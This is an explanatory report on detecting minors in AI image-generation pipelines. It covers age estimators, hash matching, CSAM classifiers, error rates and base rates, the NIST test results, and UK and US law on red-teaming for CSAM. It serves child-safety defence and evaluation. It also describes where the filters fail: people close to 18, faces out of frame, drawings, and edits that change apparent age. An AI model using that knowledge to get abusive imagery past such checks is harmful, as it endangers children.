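# Detecting minors in synthetic and edited images before generation: accuracy and technical limits

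## What has to be detected, and at which stage

An image generator is a program that creates a picture from a written description, called a prompt, or alters a photograph the user supplies. Companies that run these programs forbid their use for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is sexually explicit imagery of a minor, whether a camera or a computer produced it. A minor, or child, is a person under 18. Offenders still use image generators to make CSAM. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds online abuse imagery and works to remove it, identified 3,443 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, about 265 times its 2024 figure, according to the UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

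To enforce the ban, a company needs software that can recognise both sexual content and minors. Recognising a minor is usually the easier task when a clear photograph shows a five-year-old. It is harder when the person is close to 18, when the image is a drawing, or when the face is out of frame, and hardest when no image exists yet.

### One request, five stages

Suppose someone uploads a snapshot of a teenage actor and asks an image editor to turn it into a poster for a school play. The request is harmless, and the developer will want to allow it. The software still has to work out that the actor is a minor, because that affects what it may do with the picture. The evidence of age changes as the software processes the request.

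Long before the upload, the developer trained the model on a very large collection of captioned images, mostly from the web. These hardly ever come with a birth date, and the captions often don't indicate that an image shows a child. In *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild*, Kireev, Meier and colleagues (2025) gave a language model only the captions and asked it which images showed a child. It identified 45.9% of the images that did. Some of the misses were the model's mistakes, but many captions held no clue. For example, one image with a child in it was captioned "athletes racing during the national trials at stadium". Google had already cleaned these captions, so the model would probably miss more children with rougher ones.

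Developers filter more than abuse images from training data because removing those alone may not be enough. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that a model can combine concepts from separate images, so ordinary images of children and adult sexual images both matter. McDowell (2026) writes in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that the company Runway tries to keep all sexual content out of its training data, whether it shows minors or adults.

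The next stage is checking the prompt, where there is no face from which to estimate age. The prompt may state an age, imply one through a word such as "toddler" or a mention of a school year, or leave age out, as most requests for a picture of a person can. A text check can act on what the words state or imply, but it cannot determine how old the person in the picture will look if the user never specified it.

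The poster example also includes an upload, so the software can estimate the actor's age from the face or compare the file with a list of known abuse images. McDowell reports that Runway runs everything users supply through such a comparison and through a classifier for uncatalogued abuse images. But the upload shows the person before the edit, and photo editors routinely make people look older or younger, so the person's apparent age in the upload may not match their apparent age in the result. Developers also cannot assume that one filter covers both the text and the image. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for companies that build on its models, warns that its general moderation service checks for sexual content involving minors only in text.

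A typical text-to-image model then generates the picture by starting from random noise and refining it, guided by the prompt. Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of models, refines a compressed array of numbers, which a separate component turns into pixels at the end. Until then, a face-based age check has little to work on. The same prompt with different noise gives a different picture, so one run may produce someone who looks 16 and the next someone who looks 23.

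Only the finished picture shows how old the person in it looks. An output check examines that picture and can use every visual clue in it. It can withhold the picture from the user but cannot prevent its creation. An input check examines the prompt or the upload before generation, early enough to prevent creation, but it has to predict how old the person will look.

### True, apparent and intended age

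Much confusion about the accuracy of these systems comes from using the word "age" for three different things. True age is a person's age according to their birth certificate. Apparent age is how old a person in an image looks. Intended age is the age a prompt asks for or implies. A woman of 25 whom most people take for 17 has a true age of 25 and an apparent age of 17, and even a sharp photograph of her can't establish her true age.

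A person invented by a model has an intended age and an apparent age, but no true age. If the prompt asks for a woman of 30 and the result looks 15, the intended age is 30 and the apparent age is 15. An edited photograph starts from a real person, who has a true age, but the figure in the result may look older or younger than that person ever did.

Researchers can check software's age estimate for a photograph of a real person against that person's birth date. A synthetic person has no birth date, so researchers usually check the estimate against human judgment instead. Kireev and colleagues relied on human judgment even for ordinary web images. Two of them labelled 10,000 pictures from the image alone, marking each as "Child" if they thought it more likely than not that someone in it was under 18. Drawings, statues and cartoon characters counted, and so did partly visible bodies and poor-quality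 pictures if the labeller could still make out a child. They judged that 1,675 images contained a child and 8,262 did not, and they could not agree on the other 63.

The two labelers' agreement score, Cohen's kappa, was about 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This makes the task look slightly easier than it is. The score is consistent with the 63 images they still disagreed on after discussing their differences, so it doesn't measure how often their initial, separate labels matched. The team excluded those 63 images, where the two could not agree whether someone was under 18, from its tests of detection software. The labels are therefore a sound standard for clear cases but a weaker one for people close to 18. They also don't give ages in years, so they can't be used to measure how many years an age estimator is off.

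Apparent age matters in law as well as in research, because many legal definitions of CSAM include it. In UK law a "pseudo-photograph" is an image, however it was made, "which appears to be a photograph", and the UK government's factsheet places most AI-generated images under that heading. A separate offence covers "prohibited images" of children, which include drawings and other non-photographic pictures. A clause in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which had not come into force by August 2026, concerns realistic pornographic images of real people. It depends on whether a reasonable person looking at the image would think that someone in it is, or is pretending to be, under 16. True age matters for one of the defences, which a participant can use if, among other things, nobody shown was in fact under 16.

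Mithani's *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) describes AI-generated CSAM as generally illegal in the United States. Legal terms and penalties vary more between countries for fictional depictions, such as drawings and cartoons. Creţu and colleagues note that, as a result, lawyers still dispute the status of some generated material. A company that serves several countries therefore cannot tune its software to one legal definition.

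### The tools

Hash matching looks for images that a child-protection body has already verified and fingerprinted. The fingerprint, called a perceptual hash, is a short code that changes little when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. The software checks whether a new file's code is close enough to one on a list of these hashes. A developer needs both the matching technology and a list. OpenAI recommends Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ, among other technologies. Lists come from the Internet Watch Foundation and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material. In *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), the UK's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport announced rules that will require pornography sites to use hash matching. The method needs no estimate of age, because a person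 has already judged the image. For the same reason, it cannot detect a newly generated picture unless that picture closely resembles one on the list.

An age estimator is software that outputs an age or an age range for a face, or for a face and body. Most of those used to find minors work on faces, in two steps: a detector finds each face, and a second model estimates its age. A rule then turns the estimate into a yes or a no. Kireev and colleagues tried two such rules on Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service that returns an age range for each face. One rule flagged an image if the bottom of any range fell below 18, and the other used the midpoint instead. A face with the range 16 to 24 therefore counts as a possible child under the first rule and as an adult under the second. If the detector finds no face, both rules pass the image as free of children. An age estimator also doesn't detect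 whether a picture is sexual, so a developer has to pair it with software that does.

A CSAM classifier addresses both questions at once. It is a model trained to score how likely an image is to be CSAM, even if nobody has seen the image before. Thorn, an American nonprofit that builds child-protection technology, sells one. Google offers another, which ranks images by how urgently a human should review them. Demand is likely to grow. Martin (2026) reports in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, will require large platforms to look for never-before-seen CSAM in publicly shared content from February 2027, if Parliament approves. Outsiders know little about how well these classifiers work, because training or testing one directly requires material that almost nobody may lawfully hold.

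Vision-language models are the newest of these tools. They take an image and a question, such as whether anyone in the picture looks under 18, and answer in text. They can use clothes, setting and body proportions as well as the face, and they can attempt a drawing or a figure seen from behind, where a face-based estimator has nothing to measure. Creţu and colleagues included such models among the more than 20 child-detection methods they compared. Unlike a dedicated age estimator, a general-purpose vision-language model may not give an age in years that a tester could compare with a birth date.

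### Counting the errors

One of the tests on Amazon Rekognition illustrates the standard measures. The counts below are calculated from the rates that Kireev and colleagues published for the bottom-of-range rule, so they may be off by a few images due to rounding.

| | Image shows a child | Image shows no child | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags it | 1,074 | 421 | 1,495 |
| Software passes it | 601 | 7,841 | 8,442 |
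| Total | 1,675 | 8,262 | 9,937 |

The detection rate is the share of images that the software should flag and does flag: 1,074 of 1,675, or 64.1%. Researchers also call it recall or the true positive rate. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless images that the software wrongly flags, here 421 of 8,262, or 5.1%. Precision is the share of flagged images that deserved it: 1,074 of 1,495, or about 72%. ("Harmless" and "wrongly" refer only to the task in the test. These were ordinary web pictures, and the software was looking for children in them, not for abuse.)

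Moving to the midpoint rule cut the false alarm rate to 2.5%, but it also cut the detection rate to 61.0%. Which rule is better depends on how harmful it is to miss a child compared with wrongly blocking an adult. A vendor's results are incomplete unless they include both rates.

Accuracy, the share of all images that the software classified correctly, is an even worse guide. It is about 90% here, but software that never flagged anything would score 83%, because most of the images don't show a child. Precision also depends on the mix of images. About one in six images in this collection showed a child, and where children are rarer, precision falls even if the software's error rates stay the same.

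For estimators that output a number, researchers usually report the mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap in years between estimated and true age, in either direction. If an estimator puts a 17-year-old at 20, a 16-year-old at 15 and a 40-year-old at 45, the errors are 3, 1 and 5 years and the MAE is 3. The MAE doesn't show that only the first error puts someone on the wrong side of 18.

### Why direct tests are rare

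For most kinds of harmful output, developers routinely test safeguards by red teaming, in which they try to make the system fail and count how often it does. Here a successful test would produce CSAM, which is a crime to make or possess. Directly measuring a classifier's detection rate raises the same problem, since it requires a collection of real abuse images.

Most researchers therefore use harmless stand-ins. For ethical and legal reasons, Creţu and colleagues, for example, tested whether models could produce a child wearing glasses. Companies work under the same constraint. McDowell writes that Runway tests its models before release "to the extent legally permissible", but doesn't specify that extent. Public results on age estimation are fairly plentiful, because anyone with proper consent and data protection can test an age estimator on everyday photographs of children. Public results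 are much scarcer for CSAM classifiers and for whole systems tested on the requests they are meant to refuse.

The UK has started to change this. In its *Delegated powers memorandum* of November 2025, the UK government conceded that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they tested whether a model could produce CSAM, so developers could not verify their own safeguards. Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, let the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to listed offences, including making and possessing indecent photographs of children. The testing must investigate either whether someone built or adapted a technology to create illegal material, or whether the technology can be used that way.

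Under section 252 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations in draft before the Secretary of State can authorise particular testers. Until a developer is authorised, it has no more protection than before the Act if its test produces an illegal image. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) named AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation as likely testers, and promised a group of experts to design safeguards against leaks and look after the researchers' wellbeing. Authorisations may carry conditions and fees, and the regulations may make it a crime, punishable by a fine, to breach a condition.

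Even a complete scheme would leave testing voluntary. In *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, the Internet Watch Foundation welcomes the permission but argues that permitting tests "is not the same as requiring them", and asks for compulsory assessment before a model goes on the market. The Act does let ministers extend the UK's online safety law to AI services that generate illegal content. They must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have put forward draft regulations by then.

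American developers had no federal protection for such tests when Mithani surveyed the legal position in September 2025. Some states, including Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing from their own CSAM laws, but a state exemption does not protect against federal prosecution. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford who co-wrote a report on AI-generated CSAM, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour, a law that would let companies test their models without fear of prosecution. A public letter from the Justice Department would be quicker. In 2022 the department adopted a similar policy against charging good-faith security researchers under the federal computer-crime statute. However, a later administration could withdraw such a letter, and private agreements with individual companies would not scale.

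The objection to a safe harbour is that an offender could pose as a safety tester. To prevent this, Pfefferkorn would limit immunity to a company's own employees and contractors. That would stop a lone impostor, but it might also exclude independent academics, who are the most likely to publish their findings. For now, even specialists such as Thorn's engineers have to wait for partners who may lawfully store and review the material to tell them why one of their models performs badly. David Rust-Smith, a machine-learning engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that the organisation would do more red teaming if it could, but holds back because nobody can say which parts of the work are legally risky.

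## What arithmetic alone shows about age thresholds and rare events

Some limits on these tools follow from arithmetic alone and apply to every detector that makes mistakes. Most of the inputs below are round numbers chosen for illustration, so the results show the general pattern of errors, not the error rate of any particular product.

### The cost of a buffer

Suppose an age estimator is right on average and its errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 3.5 years. About two-thirds of its estimates then fall within 3.5 years of the true age, and its mean absolute error (MAE) is about 0.8 × 3.5, or 2.8 years. Such an estimator would be fairly good. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports a continuing test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The 33 algorithms in the August 2025 update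 had MAEs of 2.2 to 5.9 years on office portraits of people aged 18 to 24.

If the software flags everyone it estimates to be under 18, a 17-year-old passes whenever the estimate is at least one year too high. With a standard deviation of 3.5 years, one year is 1 ÷ 3.5 = 0.29 standard deviations, and about 39% of a bell curve lies more than 0.29 standard deviations above the mean. The software therefore mistakes about 39% of 17-year-olds for adults.

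The usual remedy is to add a buffer by flagging everyone whose estimated age is below a cut-off set higher than the legal limit. For a limit of 18, the cut-off is usually 25. A 17-year-old then passes only if the estimate is at least eight years too high (2.29 standard deviations), which happens about 1.1% of the time. But the software also flags about 80% of 22-year-olds, because they pass only if the estimate is at least three years too high (0.86 standard deviations), which happens about 20% of the time.

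| Cut-off | 14-year-olds passed | 17-year-olds passed | 22-year-olds flagged | 30-year-olds flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 13% | 39% | 13% | under 0.1% |
| 21 | 2.3% | 13% | 39% | 0.5% |
| 25 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 80% | 7.7% |
| 28 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 96% | 28% |

Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a more accurate estimator can reduce both. Passing no more than 1% of 17-year-olds requires a cut-off 2.33 standard deviations above 17, which is 25.1 here. If the standard deviation were half as large, a cut-off of 21.1 would meet the same 1% limit, and the software would flag about 30% of 22-year-olds.

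The share of adults that a buffer flags depends on the ages of the people in the pictures. If adults of every age from 18 to 71 are equally common, a cut-off of 25 flags about 14% of them. A service whose users mostly edit pictures of people in their early twenties would flag a share much closer to 80%. A shop customer who looks under 25 can show an identity card, but a person invented by a model has none, so a wrong flag is harder to correct.

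The mix of ages also affects the miss rate. For example, with a cut-off of 18 and a test set containing equal numbers of children of every age from 0 to 17, the software misses only 6.4% overall, because it hardly ever mistakes a small child for an adult. But it misses 39% of the 17-year-olds. Buyers should therefore ask for results by single year of age.

### Where the bell curve misleads

Real estimators do worse near 18 than this model predicts. In the model, a cut-off of 25 passes 1.1% of 17-year-olds. Hanaoka and colleagues found that the algorithms in the August 2025 update passed between 1.9% and 52% at the same cut-off. NIST calls these errors false positives because its test is meant to identify people who are old enough, but in child detection they are misses. The lowest rate for minors at that cut-off in NIST's May 2026 update was 1.7%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric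 age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

One reason is that estimators' results are often too high or too low on average. In the original 2024 test, Hanaoka and colleagues found that one algorithm overestimated the age of 17-year-olds by 2.1 to 5.4 years on average, depending on their sex and region of birth. Shifting the bell curve up by five years raises the share of 17-year-olds who pass a cut-off of 25 from 1.1% to about 20%. The same algorithm underestimated the age of 35-year-olds in almost every group. Training may have pulled its uncertain estimates towards the middle of the age range, which keeps the average error low but makes the estimates for teenagers too high.

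Errors can also be lopsided, since an estimator can overestimate a 10-year-old's age by 20 years but cannot underestimate it by more than 10. Very large errors may also be more common than a bell curve predicts. When estimates follow a bell curve centred on the true age, the mean absolute error is about 1.18 times the median absolute error. For one algorithm tested on webcam pictures from border crossings, the mean was 3.9 years and the median 2.9, a ratio of about 1.34.

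The mean absolute error (MAE) does not show any of this, and Hanaoka and colleagues call it unsuitable for judging age checks. Two algorithms in the 2025 update had MAEs of 3.1 and 3.2 years on office portraits of young adults, but at a cut-off of 25, one passed 5.3% of 17-year-olds and the other passed 17%.

Pass rates this far out in the tail also depend heavily on the standard deviation. If it grows from 3.5 years to 5, the share of 17-year-olds who pass a cut-off of 25 rises fivefold, to 5.5%. Unfamiliar or poor-quality images can cause such an increase. One algorithm in the 2024 test passed 0.6% of boys aged 14 to 17 in office portraits but 6.5% in the border pictures, although two of the six algorithms did better on the border pictures. A developer who sets a cut-off using portraits therefore can't assume that it will work on drawings or generated faces, which may differ much more from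 the training photographs.

### Rare events

Suppose a service checks a million images, 100 of which break its rules. Its classifier has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%, so it flags 90 of the violating images and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 90 ÷ 10,089, or about 0.9%.

In general, if *p* is the share of images that violate the rules (the prevalence), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, precision is *dp* ÷ (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). Only the prevalence changes in this table:

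| Violating images per million | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 90.9% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

A higher detection rate barely raises precision in the last row. A classifier that caught all 100 violating images would still have a precision of only 1.0%. For half the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%.

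People tend to overlook this, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that wrongly gives 1% of healthy people a positive result. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, even if the test never misses a case. The researchers' own detector for malicious computer commands produced far more false positives than they expected, and they only later traced the problem to the base rate. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) explains that engineers who use software to look for damage in photographs of structures have to allow for the same effect.

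The problem does not show up on balanced test sets, in which half the images are violating. On such a set, the classifier above has a precision of 98.9% and an accuracy of 94.5%. Both numbers depend on the mix of images, so neither applies to live traffic. In Kireev and colleagues' test of Amazon Rekognition, for example, precision would fall from 72% to about 11% if only one image in 100 showed a child.

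The detection rate and the false alarm rate are the better numbers to take from a test because they don't depend on its mix of harmful and harmless images. But they apply to live use only if the live images resemble the test images. A test whose harmless images are landscapes and pets will probably produce fewer false alarms than one whose harmless images are family beach photographs and young-looking adults.

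Small tests can't establish a very low false alarm rate either. If a classifier raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless images, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or 3,000 wrong flags per million harmless images. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.01%, a tester needs about 30,000 harmless images with no false alarms.

### Layers that fail together

Developers often respond to imperfect checks by adding more of them, which is called defence in depth. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), they do this because no single technique makes an AI system safe enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that everyone recommends layers but "nobody says what a layer is worth". If the layers fail independently, their combined miss rate is the product of their individual miss rates.

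If two checks each miss 10 of 100 violating images and the service blocks any image that either check flags, the number that get through depends on how much their misses overlap. If the failures are independent, the second check misses 10% of the 10 images that got past the first, so one gets through. If it misses half of those 10, five get through. If both checks miss the same 10 images, all 10 get through, as they would with the first check alone.

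Two checks can miss the same images even if they share no code or training data. Suppose 10 of the 100 images are hard to judge, perhaps because the person is close to 18 or the face is in shadow. Each check misses eight of the hard images and two of the 90 easy ones, so each still misses 10 in total. If their misses are otherwise unrelated, about 6.4 images get past both on average (10 × 0.8 × 0.8, plus a tiny number of easy ones). A third similar check would only cut that to about 5.1, compared with 0.1 if the three checks' misses were fully independent.

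Software engineers have found this pattern in experiments. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a classic study by Knight and Leveson of programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. More recently, Nogueira and colleagues tested programs written by twelve AI models on 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

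These experiments concern code, but age estimators can share errors too. Hanaoka and colleagues tested six estimators on 1,991 self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina took between the ages of 20 and 43. All six consistently overestimated his age, with mean absolute errors of 3.8 to 9.7 years, and underestimated it in very few photographs. The researchers don't know why. Averaging six estimates for a face like his would not bring the result close to the true age.

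A second check therefore helps more if it uses different evidence from the first. Two face-based estimators both fail when the face is out of frame, but a check on the prompt may still find a stated age. Checks whose weaknesses don't overlap can together miss fewer cases than they would if their errors were independent.

Adding a second check also increases false alarms if either check can block an image. If each has a false alarm rate of 1%, the combined rate is about 2%, assuming independence. If the service instead flags an image only when both checks flag it, it would make 81 correct flags and about 100 wrong ones per million images. This raises precision from 0.9% to about 45% but misses 19 of the 100 violating images. The gain in precision is smaller if both checks misjudge the same young-looking adults.

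### What happens after a flag

Whether a precision of 0.9% is acceptable depends on what the flag triggers. If it only makes an image editor refuse an edit, a wrong refusal annoys a user, who can try another picture or tool. A missed violation may produce abuse imagery of a real child. If a developer considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a wrong refusal, refusing is justified whenever the chance of a violation exceeds about 0.1%, and a precision of 0.9% is about nine times that threshold.

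Even for refusals, a wide age buffer works best alongside another check. An image editor that rejected every photograph of someone who might be under 25 would turn away most 22-year-olds, as well as a teenage actor who wants a poster for a school play. The buffer blocks far fewer legitimate requests if the developer applies it only to those that another check has marked as sexual.

Reporting someone to the authorities is different because a wrong report can lead to a police investigation of an innocent person. If a wrong report is even a tenth as bad as a miss, reporting is justified only when the chance of a violation exceeds about 9%, ten times the chance that a flagged image is a violation. Human review prevents many wrong reports, but not all. If a reviewer confirmed all 90 violating images and wrongly confirmed 1% of the harmless ones, about 100 harmless images would be reported, so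 more than half the reports would be wrong.

Reporting systems therefore add steps. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) explains that their designers assume every automated detector will produce some false alarms and that some images need an expert to judge whether they are illegal. An automated detection usually goes through three steps before it reaches the police, including an assessment by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

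Apple's 2021 design for finding known abuse images on people's devices was stricter still. As *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021) describes it, Apple would receive no alert until a device had at least 30 matches. Apple's servers would then check the matches with a second, secret hash, and an employee would review them before any report.

A threshold of 30 can greatly reduce the number of accounts wrongly flagged if errors are independent. If a service used the same rule with the 1% classifier, an account with 1,000 harmless photographs would produce 10 false alarms on average, and its chance of reaching 30 would be about one in five million. But photographs in one account are often alike. If the classifier misjudges one picture of a toddler in a paddling pool, it may well misjudge the 40 others from the same afternoon, and that family would cross the threshold in a day. *Bugs in our Pockets* also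 objects that a government could press the company to lower the threshold.

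## Age estimation on photographs of real people

The previous section represented the age estimator as a bell curve. Researchers have tested real estimators on millions of photographs of people whose ages they know, so age estimation on real photographs is the best-measured part of child detection. It is also the easiest, because most of the people faced the camera and nobody edited the photographs.

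### From a face to an age

Age estimators first find the face and align it by rotating, scaling and cropping the picture so that the eyes and mouth are always in about the same place. A neural network then condenses the pixels into a list of numbers, called features, and a smaller network turns the features into an age.

*Underage Detection through a Multi-Task and MultiAge Approach for Screening Minors* (Gaul, Fidalgo and colleagues, 2025) describes one such design. The software crops each face to 224 by 224 pixels and divides it into 196 small squares. FaRL, a network other researchers had already trained on faces, condenses the squares into 512 numbers. The final layers assign a probability to each age from 0 to 101, and the estimate is the sum of each age multiplied by its probability. If 16 and 20 each have a probability of 50%, the estimate is 18. The estimate alone doesn't show how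 uncertain it is, so many products also report a range.

Commercial age checks usually also test whether a living person is in front of the camera, according to *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026). An image editor can't run this test, because its users upload photographs.

Paplhám and Franc (2023), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Age Estimation*, compared methods of calculating age under the same conditions and found that the choice of method hardly mattered, although researchers had reported steady progress from increasingly specialised methods for a decade. Alignment, the amount of the face in the crop, image resolution and the amount of pre-training data all made more difference. A vendor's description of how its system calculates age is therefore a poor guide to the system's accuracy.

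### The NIST test

NIST's continuing test opened in September 2023 and uses about 11.5 million photographs from four government sources. NIST says developers can submit their software at most once every four months. It runs the software on photographs that the developers never see, so they cannot train on the test.

The table shows mean absolute errors in years for people aged 18 to 24. The 2024 figures cover the first six algorithms and the 2025 figures cover 33. The medians are calculated from the individual results that Hanaoka and colleagues published.

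| Source | Photographs | Best, May 2024 | Best, August 2025 | Median, August 2025 | Worst, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa photographs from Mexico | 6.2 million | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| Webcam pictures from US border crossings | 2.7 million | 3.4 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| US police mugshots | 1.5 million | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| Portraits from US immigration offices | 1.1 million | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.9 |

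Most of these pictures were taken in much more controlled conditions than the ones people upload to an image editor. According to NIST's *daon_001*, a report card for one company's algorithm, immigration officers took the office portraits against a plain background after applicants had removed their glasses. Even in the border photos, travellers were looking roughly towards a webcam. A party snapshot may show a teenager in profile, half hidden behind a friend. NIST also doesn't measure the effects of cosmetics or disguises, and the algorithms it tests are prototypes that may differ from the products on sale. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti* reports that the Age Verification Providers Association, a trade body, has pointed out that the test images differ in quality from those in real use.

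Accuracy has improved, slowly at first. In 2014, the best algorithm had an MAE of 4.3 years on the visa photographs and came within five years of the true age 67% of the time. When Hanaoka and colleagues repeated the test on the same photographs in 2024, the best MAE was 3.1 years, a little over a quarter lower. Over the next 15 months, the best MAE for 18-to-24-year-olds fell by 17% to 29%, depending on the image source.

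Algorithms still differ widely in accuracy. NIST reported that in 2014 the least accurate algorithm's errors were about twice as large as the most accurate one's. In August 2025 they were nearly three times as large on the office portraits. No single algorithm is best for every purpose. *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends* (Singal, 2026) reports that the rankings change with the ages, demographic groups, image resolution and cut-off that a buyer cares about.

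Some of the error comes from the individual photograph. In Noah Kalina's daily self-portraits, age estimates for consecutive days differed by 1.6 to 2.9 years on average, depending on the algorithm, although his pose barely changed. A 17-year-old whose estimates are near the cut-off may therefore pass in one picture and not in the next.

Hanaoka (2025), in *FATE*, gave several algorithms an earlier photograph of each person whose age they were estimating, along with the person's age at the time. This cut one algorithm's MAE from 3.0 years to 2.0 and another's from 5.5 to 3.6, which suggests that some of the error comes from people who consistently look old or young for their age. An image generator seldom has such a photograph, so it usually can't make this correction.

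### How many minors pass as adults

NIST's age-limit task, Challenge 25, uses the cut-off of 25 from the previous section. The main score is the share of 17-year-olds who pass as 25 or older, averaged over 12 groups (both sexes from six regions of birth). NIST calls this a false positive rate, but in child detection it is a miss rate.

In NIST's evaluation, the first six algorithms missed between 4.7% and 35.3% of 17-year-olds. Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation* reports that the best rate soon fell to 2.4%, in autumn 2024. It has improved little since, to 1.9% in August 2025 and 1.7% (±1 percentage point) in May 2026. The larger change is that more companies are catching up. The German company Dermalog holds the May 2026 record, but its two earlier entries missed 13% and 15%. NIST updated its results again on 29 July 2026, so buyers should check the current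 table before choosing a product.

Miss rates rise steeply with age. The next table shows the share of minors who passed the cut-off of 25 in August 2025. Each cell gives the best, median or worst result at that age, so a column may combine results from different algorithms.

| True age | Best | Median | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.1% | 1.7% | 24.6% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 2.9% | 33.6% |
| 16 | 0.8% | 4.7% | 44.4% |
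| 17 | 1.9% | 7.8% | 52.2% |

These rates are for the office portraits and a cut-off that many adults fail. When Hanaoka and colleagues weighted every age from 18 to 71 equally, the first six algorithms flagged 8% to 12% of adults at a cut-off of 25.

Age is much easier to estimate in young children than in adults. On the Mexican visa photographs, the most accurate algorithm had a mean absolute error of about four months for babies under one, compared with 3.5 years for 30-year-olds. Faces change faster in early childhood than in adulthood, so a year's difference is easier to see in a small child.

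A second NIST task, Child Online Safety, measures whether software can recognise 13-to-16-year-olds, for instance to admit them to a chat room for teenagers. In August 2025 the best MAE for this age group was about 2.0 years and the tenth-best was 3.86. In October 2024 a leading algorithm from Yoti, a British company, correctly placed only 57% of the 13-to-16-year-olds in this narrow age band, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. The algorithm also wrongly placed 8.3% of the 8-to-12-year-olds there.

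Many of these errors don't matter if an image generator only has to detect people under 18. If software estimates that a 15-year-old is 17, it fails NIST's task but still identifies a minor. The errors matter more under rules that use a lower age, such as the UK clause on images of people who appear to be under 16. According to Rijo, Ofcom considers current tools reasonably good at telling adults from minors but knows of far fewer that can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old.

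### Smaller faces and messier photographs

The number of pixels in a face limits the detail available to the software. On average, the pupils are 69 pixels apart in NIST's visa photographs and 38 apart in the border pictures. Of the 33 algorithms in the August 2025 update, 22 had a higher MAE on the border pictures than on the office portraits. One algorithm's MAE rose from 3.4 years to 5.6, and that algorithm produced no estimate for 4.3% of the border pictures. A developer has to decide what the software does when it has no estimate, because letting the image through may miss a child.

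Besides small faces, border photos often have turned heads and poor lighting. In January 2026, NIST began reporting MAE by the distance between the pupils in mugshots to measure the effect of face size more directly (Biometric Update, *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*). Mugshots have fairly uniform poses and lighting, so other differences should distort the comparison less.

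Gaul and colleagues at the University of León in Spain built their software for even harder images, to help police find abuse material in large collections of files. Missing a child can leave abuse undetected, while a false alarm only takes up an officer's time. They therefore set the software to detect 99% of minors and measured how many of its flags were correct.

They combined public collections of faces into a training set of about 303,000 images and a test set of about 109,000. They inspected the images with the largest errors and removed those that had a clearly wrong age or did not show a real face. They made the main test, ASORES-39k, from 38,924 of the remaining images and a harder one, ASWIFT-20k, from 20,560. The harder test contains strongly turned heads, intense expressions, and dark, blurred or faded pictures.

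An ordinary age estimator had to flag every face it judged to be under 32, rather than under 18, to miss only 1% of the minors in the main test. This 14-year buffer is twice the usual seven years. At that cut-off, only 45% of the faces it flagged belonged to minors.

The researchers then added a second output that directly predicts whether the person is under 18. Precision rose to 58%, while the share of minors detected stayed the same. They also added three more outputs, for ages 12, 15 and 21, and improved the training data, which raised precision to 60%. On the harder test, these changes raised precision from 38% to 47% and the detection rate from 98.1% to 99.0%.

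The Spanish result seems to contradict Hanaoka and colleagues, who found no advantage in a dedicated yes-or-no classifier in NIST's test, but it is better evidence on this point. The Spanish researchers trained the extra output separately and compared versions with and without it. Five of the first six developers in NIST's test had not built a dedicated classifier. Rijo explains that their software estimated the age and compared it with the cut-off.

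The 99% detection rate calls for more caution because the researchers chose the threshold to produce that rate on the main test. The rate therefore doesn't show how well the threshold works on new images. The harder test shows this only partly, because about three-fifths of its images also appear in the main test.

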